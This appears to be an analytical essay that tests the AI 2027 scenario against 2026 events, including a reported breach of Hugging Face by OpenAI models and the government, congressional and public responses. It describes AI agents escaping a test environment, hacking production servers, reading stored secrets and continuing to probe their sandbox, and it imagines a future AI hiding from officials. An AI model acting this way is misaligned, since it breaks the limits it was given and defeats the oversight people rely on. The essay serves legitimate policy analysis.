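The 65% is an average of very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion AI 2027 predicted, while scores on a well-known programming test rose much more slowly than it predicted. Averaging the individual predictions, rather than the categories, gives 75%. The team also found that the leader in the American race was at most two months ahead, compared with three to nine months in AI 2027.

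If AI kept advancing at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

The Pentagon's contracts and public hostility to AI both came earlier than in AI 2027, so it would be a mistake to slow the scenario's politics by the same factor as its AI progress. If AI progresses more slowly than in the scenario and opposition forms sooner, opponents will have more time to organise than they do in AI 2027. How much more is uncertain, since the grade leaves out all AI developments in 2026.

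### Counting the days after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This is the nearest real event to the October leak in AI 2027, but OpenAI's models had already done some harm, while the leaked memo only warns of what Agent-4 might do.

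Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Altman was on Capitol Hill on 29 July. The next day, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called for Congress to investigate. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman to ask for a briefing.

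The table counts from 9 July, the date Hugging Face gives for the start of the hacking (Washington Examiner, *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*). Other accounts put the start on the weekend of 11 July, which would make each figure two days shorter.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 7 |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its models | 12 |
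| 31 July | House Democrats ask for a briefing | 22 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish reports | 48 |
| 31 August | OpenAI answers a congressman's questions | 53 |
| 25 September | The US and China announce a channel for AI incidents | 78 |
| 29 September | The White House accord on AI, which is voluntary | 82 |

Legislators paid attention within about three weeks, close to the speed depicted in AI 2027, but they got much less than they wanted. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had asked OpenAI for its logs. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" because the company hadn't released the logs and had mostly pointed him to material it had already published. The independent analysis was also limited, as Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at the events of 7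 to 13 July.

Some of the longest delays came before any politician could have known. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure, and an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. On 19 July, three days after the disclosure, OpenAI's agents were still finding weaknesses in the machines that ran their tests.

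No law seems to have required the companies to disclose the breach. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the breach probably fell below the thresholds in existing reporting laws, so what politicians learned depended on what companies chose to publish. As the victim, Hugging Face had good reasons to publish. But the same agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. If they had broken into only those systems, no outside company would have raised the alarm. In AI 2027, Agent-4 does all its early sabotage inside OpenBrain, so the public doesn't find out until a whistleblower comes forward.

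### An evening to stop a model, 19 days to bring it back

The fastest government action of the year came a month before the breach. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to block all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had published its safety report on them three days earlier. The order covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

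The Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known time the US has used export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in hacking. It considered the problem narrow and complained that the letter gave no details.

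On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. During the freeze, investors had warned that it was helping China's open-source developers catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said instead that the government reversed the freeze because his department had approved Fable 5 after analysing it with Anthropic for two weeks.

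This is good evidence for the speed depicted in the slowdown ending, because an administration can stop a leading model in an evening under existing law, without Congress, a court or even a detailed explanation. It is also some evidence for the race ending, in which fear of China makes every pause hard to sustain.

But the government gave up very little when it stopped Fable 5. The model was so new that few people could have come to rely on it, and customers still had Anthropic's older models. Anthropic's relations with the White House had also been bad since at least February, when Trump banned its products from government. He might have hesitated longer to stop a model from a company he liked, and the President in AI 2027 likes OpenBrain.

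### Rules that bind

Legislation took far longer. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The Act's first bans applied in February 2025, and the Commission could start fining the developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. The EU has postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, until December 2027. ChatGPT's release 19 months after the proposal caused part of the delay, because legislators had to add rules for a kind of product that the first draft hardly covered.

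American states have been quicker, though they often leave a long gap between passing a law and applying it.

| State law | Passed by the legislature | Takes effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, on discrimination by AI in employment | May 2024 | January 2026 | 19 months |
| New York, RAISE Act on safety at large AI developers | June 2025 | January 2027 | 18 months |
| California, on transparency at large AI developers | September 2025 | January 2026 | Under 4 months |

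California's speed is a little misleading, because its governor had vetoed a tougher bill from the same sponsor, Scott Wiener, a year earlier.

In AI 2027, about 15 months after the first superhuman programmer appears, officials routinely defer to Agent-5 without checking its advice. A law passed on the day the programmer appeared would take effect after that point if it followed New York's timetable. On that schedule, only laws that already exist in early 2027 are much use. Legislatures usually delay the date a law takes effect so that companies can prepare, but a frightened legislature could make a law effective at once.

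### A hostile public with other priorities

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's net approval is −35% in July 2027, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem by October.

The first figure looks realistic. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, eight months before the scenario's date for that figure, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. The balance of opinion was therefore −33, or lower if some voters had no opinion. However, NBC asked about a technology, while the scenario's figure is for a company, and many people who fear AI like the chatbot they use. Still, the result favours AI 2027 over Harms, who had expected AI companies to be better at public relations.

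It is much less clear that voters treat AI as a priority. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. This doesn't mean that the scenario's 20% has already been reached, because that figure counts people who name AI as the most important problem, and a voter can have several major factors. Shortly before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarised polls as showing that people widely distrust AI but rank it low among the issues that decide their votes. McGuire had likewise found AI missing from Gallup's list of main concerns.

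Politicians can safely ignore something that most voters dislike but few vote on. So the share of voters who name AI as their top issue is probably a better figure to watch than the share who dislike it, and on that measure the public may be roughly where AI 2027 places it before the leak.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and opposition to data centres helped shape some of the closest races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). In Texas and Ohio, where companies are building many data centres, Democrats campaigned on unease about them and beat Republicans in races for governor and senator.

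AI can't explain the whole result. The President's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) mentions strong national headwinds against Republicans. Much of the anger about data centres concerns electricity bills, and a government could satisfy those voters with cheaper power without restricting the training of new models.

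Two political funding networks with money from the AI industry took opposite sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, which has backing from Anthropic, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, 41 of whom won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. Leading the Future's candidates won more often mostly because it tended to support candidates in safe seats.

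Its money had the most effect in a June primary, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act. He lost, although Public First had spent $15 million to help him. That fits the evidence that campaigns can move votes when party labels don't decide the choice. The spending also backfired, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October the AI networks were changing tactics in response to hostility from both parties' voters. The two biggest networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

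None of this suggests that an AI company could easily buy an election in 2026. But an industry doesn't need to win an election to avoid regulation. After the vote, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that no AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The President can also veto a law, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

Inquiries are easier. When the Homeland Security Democrats wrote to OpenAI in July, they were in the minority and could only ask. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, 156 days after their letter. Casar and Senator Ed Markey have promised close oversight, and Markey has spoken of a great many subpoenas. In AI 2027, Congress issues subpoenas in the same month as the leak. If such a leak happened in October 2027, this Congress could probably act as quickly.

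So the opposition formed early enough to take part in the decisions of 2027 and 2028, which it cannot do in AI 2027. Its ability to stop anything would still depend mainly on the President, unless enough Republicans joined the Democrats to override him. The next chance to replace him is the November 2028 election, some months after deference to AI becomes routine in the scenario.

### Eight weeks of talks with China

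In the scenario, Chinese diplomats suggest AI arms control in August 2027, without success. The real governments had started talking a year earlier. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, to hold a regular dialogue that would meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of incidents. The White House and Beijing did not agree on a name for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes an American text about "Super Intelligence" and a nearly identical Chinese text about AI.

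US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

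According to Bessent, this goes well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It came eight weeks after the dialogue was announced. In the race ending, American commanders do the opposite and take humans out of the loop in 2028.

A principle like this is easy to agree on, because both sides already say they believe in it and would struggle to see inside each other's command centres. The US had tightened controls on chip exports days before the summit, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough there. The talks make a phone call during a crisis more likely, which could save weeks, but they have barely begun the years of argument about inspection that preceded earlier arms treaties.

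### Would stronger AI get the same response?

The events of 2026 give some support both to people who expect governments to keep up and to people who expect them to fail. The briefing request after 22 days and the order against Fable 5 support the first view. The second is supported by the breach's main political results after more than four months, which were letters, reports, a voluntary accord and a promise to keep talking. Governments seem more likely to keep up when a President can act alone than when a new law is needed, but neither side can assume that the same would hold for an AI like Agent-5.

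A worse incident might get a much faster response. The Hugging Face breach exposed code and credentials, and most voters will never notice it. If an AI killed people, Congress might act within days, as it has after other disasters.

But a more capable AI might cause fewer visible incidents. OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions against a company that knew how to look for them. Agent-5 would have no reason to be so conspicuous, and governments can't start responding until somebody notices. Agent-5 would also be advising the people who have to respond, whereas Commerce officials in 2026 could suspend a model without consulting it.

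Public hostility may not last either. The White House in AI 2027 answers it with job training, unemployment insurance and a booming stock market, and continues the race. Voters who dislike data centres today might accept them if AI improved medicine and made most people richer, or they might become far angrier if they lost their jobs to it first. Their current opinions about chatbots and electricity bills are weak evidence of how they would react.

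People could also get used to incidents like this. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Three such cases in one summer might build support for binding rules, but officials might also conclude from them that a company can deal with an escaped AI and report on it afterward. Those officials would then be slower to react to an AI that was hiding from them.
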